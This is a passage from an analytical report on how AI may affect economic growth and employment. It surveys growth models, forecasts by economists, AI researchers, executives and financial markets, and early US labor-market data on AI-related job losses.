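The criticism about technological progress concerns a wider disagreement over whether the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. If a builder can produce house plans instantly but still needs six months to build each house, better software won't double the supply of homes. In the strictest case, where every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law, the idea behind Amodei's argument about the last 10% of a job, applies to the whole economy:

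maximum output ÷ current output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work AI does)

If AI did half of all work instantly and for free, output could at most double. Real economies are more flexible because customers can buy more of whatever gets cheaper and firms can build more machines. But output would still be limited as long as AI can't do some essential tasks.

Bottlenecks particularly limit AI's effect on research in Korinek and colleagues' model. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because research still needs physical work such as experiments and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, on which *AI 2027* is based almost entirely.

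The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are also skeptical of explosive growth. A prediction that the world will be ten times richer in 15 years, they point out, requires growth of 16.6% a year and would make it 100 times richer in 30. According to Nolan, Moll lists five conditions for an AI growth explosion:

- Automation spreads far faster than it has before.
- People keep spending on the things AI makes cheap.
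- There is enough demand for all the new output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI improves itself through automated research.

Large job losses don't require an explosion, though. Unemployment would pass 10% in the extreme scenario well before anyone was ten times richer.

Bottlenecks limit growth more reliably than they protect jobs, because the valuable work they create is only open to people who can do it. In the extreme scenario, the wages of electricians, carers and other workers outside knowledge work are a third higher than they would be without AI because their work has become scarce. Meanwhile, nearly one in five people who began in knowledge work is unemployed.

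GATE, a 2025 model by Erdil and colleagues for the research group Epoch AI, shows how growth could take off instead. Investment buys more chips and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks. That raises output, and people invest some of the extra output in still more chips. Tasks in GATE depend on one another, so bottlenecks slow growth at first. But the model assumes that enough computing power will eventually let AI do every task, so each bottleneck is temporary.

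The ability to reproduce workers makes the difference. Suppose a data center does the work of 1,000 people and earns back its cost in two years. If its owners spend all the earnings on more data centers, the AI workforce grows by 50% in the first year. Korinek and colleagues assume that the human labor force grows by 0.33% a year. While people are still essential, the slow growth of the labor force limits economic growth. Once people are no longer essential, output can grow as fast as investors can build data centers.

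The two arguments are compatible because they describe economies with different amounts of automation. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the research and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share. Automating research alone might not be enough. Even full automation leaves some limits, such as the supply of land, and NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests that energy, food and housing could become relatively more expensive. Bottlenecks imply that output would rise gradually as AI takes over one kind of work after another, whereas GATE implies that growth could look almost normal for years and then accelerate sharply.

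### Where the models get their dates

None of these models can be used to predict when disruption will begin, because the economists who built them chose the timing themselves. Acemoglu's formula does not include time. He chose a period of ten years and estimated how many tasks would be worth automating by the end of it. If AI reached the same point in three years, the formula would still give 0.66%. Korinek and colleagues chose 2030 and assumed different levels of capability and adoption for that date. In earlier work, Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared economies in which transformative AI arrives in five years or in twenty, according to the NBER article.

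GATE comes closest to producing a date, because it calculates how quickly investment and computing power grow. But its users must assume how much computing power full automation would require, because nobody knows. Erdil, who helped build it, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Believing that AI could cause explosive growth is therefore not a reason to expect such growth in 2027.

The models can show what would follow if a particular forecast of AI capability and adoption were right. Korinek and colleagues find that their three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Their growth curves imply that at the end of 2027 AI would be involved in about 2% of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, people would by then have lost only about as much work as they lose by 2030 in the substantial scenario,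 where unemployment is 4.6%. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would probably be somewhat higher than that, because the change would be faster and displaced workers would find it harder to move.

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly capability, adoption and productivity are rising. It should be possible to tell from these measures which scenario is closest before it is clear from unemployment. A mild recession could easily hide a one-point rise in unemployment at the end of 2027, but by then AI would be involved in almost twice as much work in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one.

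## Surveys of economists, AI researchers and forecasters

Korinek and colleagues had to assume how capable AI would be in 2030 and how much people would use it. In surveys, people forecast both, and then the effects on growth and jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough survey so far in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the US public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest researched AI policy.

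The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 147 finished it, or about 3%, and 26 of those did not meet the criteria. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference. But no weighting can correct for whatever makes some experts more willing than others to spend eight hours on questions about AI.

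### Three levels of AI progress

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but it didn't matter whether anyone was using it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
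| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs rapidly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters' | 45% | 42% | 13% |
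| The public's | 41% | 41% | 18% |

AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave them 61%. These figures are the probability that a panel of experts would choose either scenario as the closest match. The slow scenario was the lowest option, so it also had to cover the views of anyone who thought AI would stall.

### Large advances, small effects

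Economists then forecast the US economy, first on their actual beliefs about AI and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. These are their median answers:

| | Starting point | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
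| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labor share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Most respondents therefore expected large advances in AI by 2030 but almost no change in economic trends. The other groups gave similar answers for 2030. The groups' forecasts differed more for 2050 in a scenario of rapid AI progress, where AI experts expected 5.3% growth and 8% unemployment.

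The forecasts look inconsistent, but they aren't. Economists' median growth forecasts for the period to 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives:

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

If economists raised the probability of rapid AI progress from 14% to 50%, their forecast would rise only to about 2.8%. Being far too pessimistic about the technology would not affect their forecast much, because they don't expect even very capable AI to transform the economy quickly.

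Their most common reason was that firms take a long time to adopt new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, and problems unrelated to AI, such as trade wars and an aging population. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. The respondents who forecast the fastest growth expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

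The economists did expect AI to have some effect. Their growth forecast for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Most of those nine were close to 2%.

### Job losses that the unemployment rate would miss

The unemployment forecasts make the rapid scenario look milder than it is. In the slow scenario, the median economist expects 61.5% participation and 5% unemployment at the beginning of 2030. In the rapid one, participation is about 2.2 points lower and unemployment is one point higher. Together, these imply about 7 million fewer people in work, of whom about 6 million would have left the labor force. If they all kept looking for jobs, unemployment would be about 9.4%, which is close to the 10% in Anthropic's "recession-level" tier. (This is a rough estimate, because it combines median answers to separate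 questions.)

Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, a difference of about 10 million people. The annual participation rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

The economists also differ from Amodei on who would lose work. They expect business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labor force in 2050, the same share as now, even with rapid progress. They expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from about 13% to 8%, perhaps because the rapid scenario includes capable robots. Their forecasts of which occupations will grow by 2030 are unrelated to the 2023 exposure scores. Under rapid progress, superforecasters expect business and analytical jobs to fall to 16% of the labor force by 2050, and AI experts expect them to fall to 18%.

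Median forecasts also don't show how uncertain forecasters are. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2030, the standard deviation for unemployment was about 2.5 percentage points. The 10% at the bottom of Amodei's range is therefore about two standard deviations above the median of 5%, which makes it unlikely but far from impossible. The pooled forecasts also give about a one-in-seven chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had stopped working.

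### Whether economists underrate AI

The coding parts of the scenarios are the easiest to compare with current AI. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Less than two months after the survey closed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, meaning that it could do about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. By that measure, AI passed the slow scenario's standard more than four years early.

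The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all of the five-day jobs. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week, so it would succeed on roughly half of them. If its 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will succeed on 80% of week-long tasks by the summer of 2027. "Almost all" means more than 80%, but AI could easily reach that level well before the end of 2030.

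METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, which makes AI look better. METR's human completion times come from people new to the work, but this matters less here because a newly hired freelancer is also new to it.

AI has advanced fastest in coding, but the survey's moderate scenario also includes robots and driverless cars. In their written comments, respondents who departed from the scenarios usually expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. AI that excelled at office work but was poor at physical tasks such as washing dishes would still be very disruptive for office workers, but the survey has no separate scenario for it.

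Economists do seem to have underestimated how fast AI would learn to code, but correcting that wouldn't change their economic forecasts much. Karger and colleagues calculated where the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounted for only 0.3% of it. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounted for 16%, and most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI and much less about economics. That seems right for Amodei and Acemoglu, but not for the economists in this survey. (Some of the 16% may still be disagreement about AI, since two people can imagine different things when they read "rapid".)

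A critic therefore has to show that economists underestimate what very capable AI would do to the economy. This is hard to show for 2030, because AI could reach the abilities in the scenario as late as the end of that year. The jobs forecasts are for the beginning of 2030 and the growth forecast is a five-year average, so they might cover little or no time in which employers could use such AI.

The forecasts for 2050 are much harder to defend. They imply that the economy would be growing about as fast as it did in the 1990s, even two decades after AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Electricity took decades to raise productivity partly because people had to redesign factories around it, but AI that surpassed people at most tasks could do much of the equivalent redesign itself. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data,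 which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. The data showed 40 years of growth between 0% and 5%, which may have made respondents reluctant to forecast a rate as high as 15%.

### The June 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute also tracks how views change by surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In February 2026, the panel considered the same scenarios and gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

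The panel answered questions about AGI in April and May, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
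- It costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Without that assumption, the dates are later. Experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier under the same assumption, which makes the overall chance by then about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

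These dates are also a poor guide to when disruption will start. AI could displace millions of people without beating the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation. On the other hand, a system that costs five times as much as an employee would qualify as AGI, but few firms would replace anyone with it.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, AI may have reached eight hours in 2026.

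The panel's error on one benchmark doesn't mean its 2050 forecast is wrong. Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI by 2030 were no better at predicting AI progress in 2025 than people who expected it later. But a panel that underestimated progress so badly over a few months should probably move its long-term forecasts at least somewhat earlier too.

Its members had already begun to expect AI to have a larger impact. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Although AI improved a lot in the nine months between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average answer rose only modestly, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts.

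### How wording changes AI researchers' answers

AI researchers know the technology better than economists do, but their forecasts depend heavily on the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people in fall 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts were decades apart:

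| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found similar gaps. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

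Some researchers may also have read "automation" as the actual replacement of workers, although both questions asked only about what was feasible. Experts on forecasting make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, describes the 2116 estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which respondents were told to ignore.

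A subtler change of wording doubled the forecast time for tasks. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers for years, as in "When will this be 50% likely?", and the answers put the 50% date 17 years away. They asked the other half for probabilities, as in "How likely is this within 20 years?", and those answers put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. This one survey can therefore be cited for 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

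A survey's wording can also lead people to misread its results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of its members would choose the rapid-progress scenario in 2030. The answer, 23%, looked like the probability of rapid progress by then. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario, and that most of the others will choose the moderate one, thinks rapid progress has almost no chance of being the panel's main choice. The institute corrected its report after critics including titotal pointed this out.

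The 10% chance by 2027 is one of the few survey results about that year. It covers every task, including physical ones, which is far more than AI would need to do to cause widespread disruption. Researchers gave this estimate three years ago, when no AI could do hour-long software tasks even half the time. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, though this is fairly normal for such a large survey.

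Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) give some idea of more recent views in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to become better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but academics were more skeptical than researchers at AI companies that this would lead to explosive growth.

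Experts have long named dates around the middle of the century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Such similar answers before and after a decade of enormous progress could mean that the experts were right all along, or that people say "a few decades from now" when they don't know. It is hard to tell which, because the surveys used different definitions and asked different people.

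### "We Must Act Now"

The July 2026 statement that Acemoglu signed, "We Must Act Now", is the closest to a joint position among economists. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it came out, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had almost 2,000 signatures.

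The statement gives no date for disruption. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints all three short paragraphs of it. The only timeframe is in the first sentence, which says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", or by July 2036. The statement says this "could" transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, and lists large-scale job displacement as one of the risks. It doesn't estimate how likely this is, how many jobs are at risk or when people might lose them. Axios thinks the organizers got such broad agreement by keeping the text vague.

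People signed for different reasons. Korinek said that societies may have "only a few years" to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to earlier technologies. Acemoglu, who doubts that AGI is near, wants companies to stop trying to build AI that replaces people and instead develop tools that help people. The economist John Cochrane criticized the statement for asking policymakers to steer a technology "before they have any idea what they're doing". He argued that this kind of steering had ruined nuclear power.

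The signatures show that many prominent economists now take the possibility of rapid change seriously, but not that they expect mass unemployment. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

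## What business executives and financial markets expect

Executives decide how many people their firms hire, so they know things about future hiring that economists have to guess. Investors have less say over hiring, but they have a reason to forecast carefully because they lose money when they misjudge the economy. Executives in recent surveys expect AI to cut jobs slowly, but most of the detailed answers predate this year's large gains in AI capability.

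### What firms report and what they expect

Two surveys from the winter of 2025–26 tried to isolate AI's effect on headcount. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It asked them how AI had affected the number of employees in their own business over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect that number over the next three. Executives chose one of five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%.

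Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 748 executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs) of US firms, how AI had changed employment at their firms in 2025 and how they expected it to do so in 2026. Most of the executives belong to a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta.

Two other surveys are narrower. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) covers firms in New York and northern New Jersey in August 2026. American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* covers 206 bank executives.

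| Survey | What AI had done | What executives expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | No effect on headcount in three years at more than 90% of firms | 0.7% fewer jobs within three years; 1.2% fewer at US firms |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Essentially no effect in 2025 | 0.4% fewer US jobs in 2026 |
| New York Fed, service firms that use AI | In six months, 4% had laid people off because of AI, 15% had hired fewer and 13% had hired more | – |
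| American Banker | Cuts at 3% of executives' firms | Significant cuts within a year, according to 33% of executives at large national banks |

The surveys agree closely on what has already happened. The share of AI-using service firms in the New York area that laid off workers rose from 1% in 2025 to 4% in 2026, but just over a third of these firms had retrained workers because of AI.

The expected cut of 1.2% at US firms equals about 1.6 million jobs over three years, or 540,000 a year, based on the roughly 136 million US jobs implied by the CFO survey's figures. Losses at that rate would raise unemployment by about 0.16 percentage points if displaced people took six months to find work, and by about 0.3 points if they took a year. The CFOs' forecast of a 0.4% cut in a single year implies nearly the same pace, at 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 78,000 to 925,000).

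Yotzov and colleagues put the loss at 1.75 million jobs across all four countries. That looks too low, because US firms alone would account for nearly all of it. The estimate is probably low because they averaged the countries by number of responses, and the United States supplied only about a sixth of the answers despite having by far the most workers.

The method may also hide some large cuts, because it counts every expected fall in staff of more than 5% as 7.5%, whether the executive had 6% or 40% in mind. About 8% of firms expected a fall of more than 5%. If those firms cut 20% of their staff on average, the four-country figure would be 1.7% instead of 0.7%.

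The executives expect AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over three years but total output by only 0.8%, so they expect to need slightly fewer people. In a smaller UK sample, executives who expected cuts said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Reduced hiring would mostly hurt people looking for work and wouldn't appear in layoff counts.

### Which jobs executives expect to lose

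The two large surveys differ on which industries will lose the most jobs. US finance executives expect job cuts of 1.2% in 2026, three times the national average, and more than half of the 502,000 jobs expected to be lost are in other high-skill services. In the UK, the largest expected cuts are in wholesale and retail (2% over three years) and hotels and restaurants (1.8%). These industries employ few of the junior office workers Amodei warned about.

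Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. For office and administrative support, they mentioned replacement twice as often as enhancement. For computing jobs, they mentioned replacement about six times for every ten mentions of enhancement. On average, the CFOs expect routine clerical work to shrink by 2.2 percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, and skilled technical work to grow by 1.4 points. *AI 2027* describes nearly the opposite, with programmers suffering first.

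Press coverage made the CFO survey's findings sound more alarming than they were. In the survey, 44% of the CFOs described some role or responsibility that AI would replace, and those firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by an average of only 0.55% in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported this as 44% planning AI-related job cuts. It also called the 502,000 figure a ninefold increase on the 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the CFOs' figure includes jobs that firms don't fill.

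### How much weight to give the executives

Executives' forecasts of AI layoffs have been too high so far. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) found that 13% of service firms in August 2025 expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. A year later, 4% reported AI layoffs in the previous six months. In 2024, about 13% had also expected layoffs, but only 1% reported any in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts and reports cover different halves of each year, but expectations exceeded reported layoffs both times.

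Executives' forecasts of total employment are more useful but still exaggerated. Yotzov and colleagues compared years of earlier forecasts with what happened. In one of their panels, firms that expected to grow 10 percentage points faster than others over the next year grew about 4.7 points faster. Forecasts three years ahead are likely to be less accurate, given how fast the technology is changing.

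The executives may also expect too little. The average respondent used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and they answered before AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped in 2026. Even before that jump, the cut that UK executives forecast had grown from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the following winter.

Executives' forecasts also cover only their own firms. A firm that plans no job cuts may still lose customers to a startup that runs on AI, as Amodei expects slow adopters to do. New firms also hire people, so the surveys could be wrong in either direction. US employees, asked the same question, expected AI to increase jobs at their employers by 0.5%.

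A few later answers reach into 2027. In the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026), which covers May and early June, the median firm expected its full-time staff to grow by 1.5% in 2027. The figure in the previous survey, the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026), was 1.4%. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview between the two, and it made no visible difference to hiring plans. In a St. Louis Fed survey from May, nearly half of firms expected no noticeable effect of AI on staffing over the next year, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*

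Goldman Sachs thinks a wave of AI layoffs is still coming, but later than expected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year, which would be most of 2027. Such a market protects people who have jobs, but those who lose them take longer to find new ones, so a given number of layoffs would raise unemployment more than it would if employers were hiring more.

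### Reading a prediction market

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 10 cents, traders think the event is roughly 10% likely. A contract that pays out if official unemployment reaches 10% is easy to settle, but it would pay out whether or not AI was the cause. A contract on job losses caused by AI would address the question more directly, but someone would have to decide whether AI had caused them.

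Prices can also overstate the probability of unlikely events that are years away. Suppose unemployment has a 3% chance of reaching 10% before the end of 2029. A trader who bets against it at the fair price pays 97 cents and usually gets a dollar back three years later, a return of about 1% a year. If a safe bond pays 4%, the trader has no reason to make that bet until the contract that pays out if unemployment reaches 10% costs about 14 cents. A price of 14 cents could therefore reflect a real probability anywhere from 3% to 14%, unless the platform pays interest on the trader's money. Prices are even less reliable for contracts with little trading.

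Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people compete for accuracy instead of money, avoids this problem. But its best-known AI question is about capability rather than employment. It requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on two sets of academic and programming problems. AI could displace office workers without being able to assemble the car.

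### What interest rates can reveal

Stock prices react to stories about AI, as they did to Citrini's, but a fall doesn't show when investors expect disruption. Bonds may be better evidence, because each one covers a fixed number of years. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would already be high.

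Their argument works whether AI turns out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterward. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simple version is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person + yearly risk of extinction

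Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. θ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Suppose impatience is 0.5% a year, normal growth is 1.5% and θ is 1. The real rate is then 2%. Now suppose investors think growth might jump to 15% a year after three years, about the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The yield on a ten-year bond would depend on how likely they thought this was:

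| Chance of the jump in growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.6% |

These yields are lower than a simple average of the two outcomes because people value the bond's payment most if the boom never comes. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 2.2 percentage points to yields.

In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2%. On these assumptions, investors saw very little chance of explosive growth by 2030. Those yields predate this year's progress in AI, but even a 3% yield in late 2026 would imply a chance of only about 16%, assuming expectations about AI explained the whole increase.

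Bond investors may be wrong. Panels of experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress over periods of a few months, and there is no obvious reason why bond traders would do better. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that anyone who knows better can make money by borrowing at today's long-term rates or betting against long-term bonds. Those trades should eventually correct the price. But few people would risk their savings on a bet that can lose money for years and pays off when AI has probably either made them rich anyway or killed them.

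Higher rates would be hard to interpret too. AI companies borrow heavily to build data centers, which can push up rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth. Large government deficits can do the same. An aging population that saves more pushes rates down.

Expected job losses are harder to infer from interest rates. If many workers fear that AI will replace them, they may save more, which lowers rates and could partly offset the effect of expected growth. And if AI is a "so-so" technology that replaces people without making anyone much richer, bond investors have little extra growth to anticipate.

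Interest rates are therefore much better evidence about explosive growth than about a 2027 start to job losses. Even if AI made the economy 8.3% larger by 2030, as in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the ten-year yield would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points if growth then returned to normal. Bond yields can move that much in a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

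## What labor-market data show so far

Economists studying employment records have found no mass displacement of workers by AI in the United States so far. They have found that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but they disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

### The national totals

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Employment in the household survey rose by only 22,000, so most of November's fall in unemployment came from the shrinking labor force.

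"Breakeven" is the number of jobs the economy has to add each month to keep unemployment steady. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Dallas Fed estimate that breakeven fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to slightly below zero in late 2025, mainly because of lower immigration. Other estimates for 2026 run as high as 50,000, a difference of about 600,000 jobs a year. AI could be displacing that many people without anyone being able to tell from the payroll total, because nobody knows how many jobs the economy would otherwise have added.

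The totals also swing a lot from month to month. Payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The largest loss that Rainey lists for November was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work. AI is more likely to displace workers in insurance, where Carbonaro reports that employment has fallen for 13 months in a row, but that decline alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. AI also creates jobs, and Rainey credits investment in it with helping manufacturing grow.

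Jobs are hard to find. In November, about 1.9 million people had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. They made up 28% of the unemployed, which Lichtenberg reports is the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

Productivity data don't yet show a surge from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

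The labor share of income looks more worrying. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Measures that also count what the self-employed earn from their work are higher. AI could be shifting income from workers to owners, but the labor share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. Inflation is another possible cause, since hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%.

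### How researchers look for an effect

To separate AI from everything else, researchers compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with occupations that aren't. They measure how employment or unemployment has changed in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and take the difference:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

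If bookkeeper employment fell 4% and roofer employment rose 3%, the estimate would be −7 percentage points. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, would not change the estimate.

The method assumes that, without AI, employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount. But bookkeepers and roofers also differ in education, in whether they can work from home and in how higher interest rates affect their employers. The method misses any effect AI has on both groups equally. It can also exaggerate losses. When a bookkeeper becomes a roofer, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap widens by more than the one bookkeeping job that disappeared.

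### Studies of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations across the economy. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix should be shifting away from the jobs most at risk. The lab's researchers wrote for the think tank Brookings that the labor market had been broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). However, the occupational mix could stay almost the same even if employers hired many fewer 23-year-olds.

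In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured occupations' exposure to AI partly by actual use. They counted a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and people were using Claude for it at work, and they gave it half weight if Claude was only helping. In theory, AI could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%.

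Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% whose jobs had no measured exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

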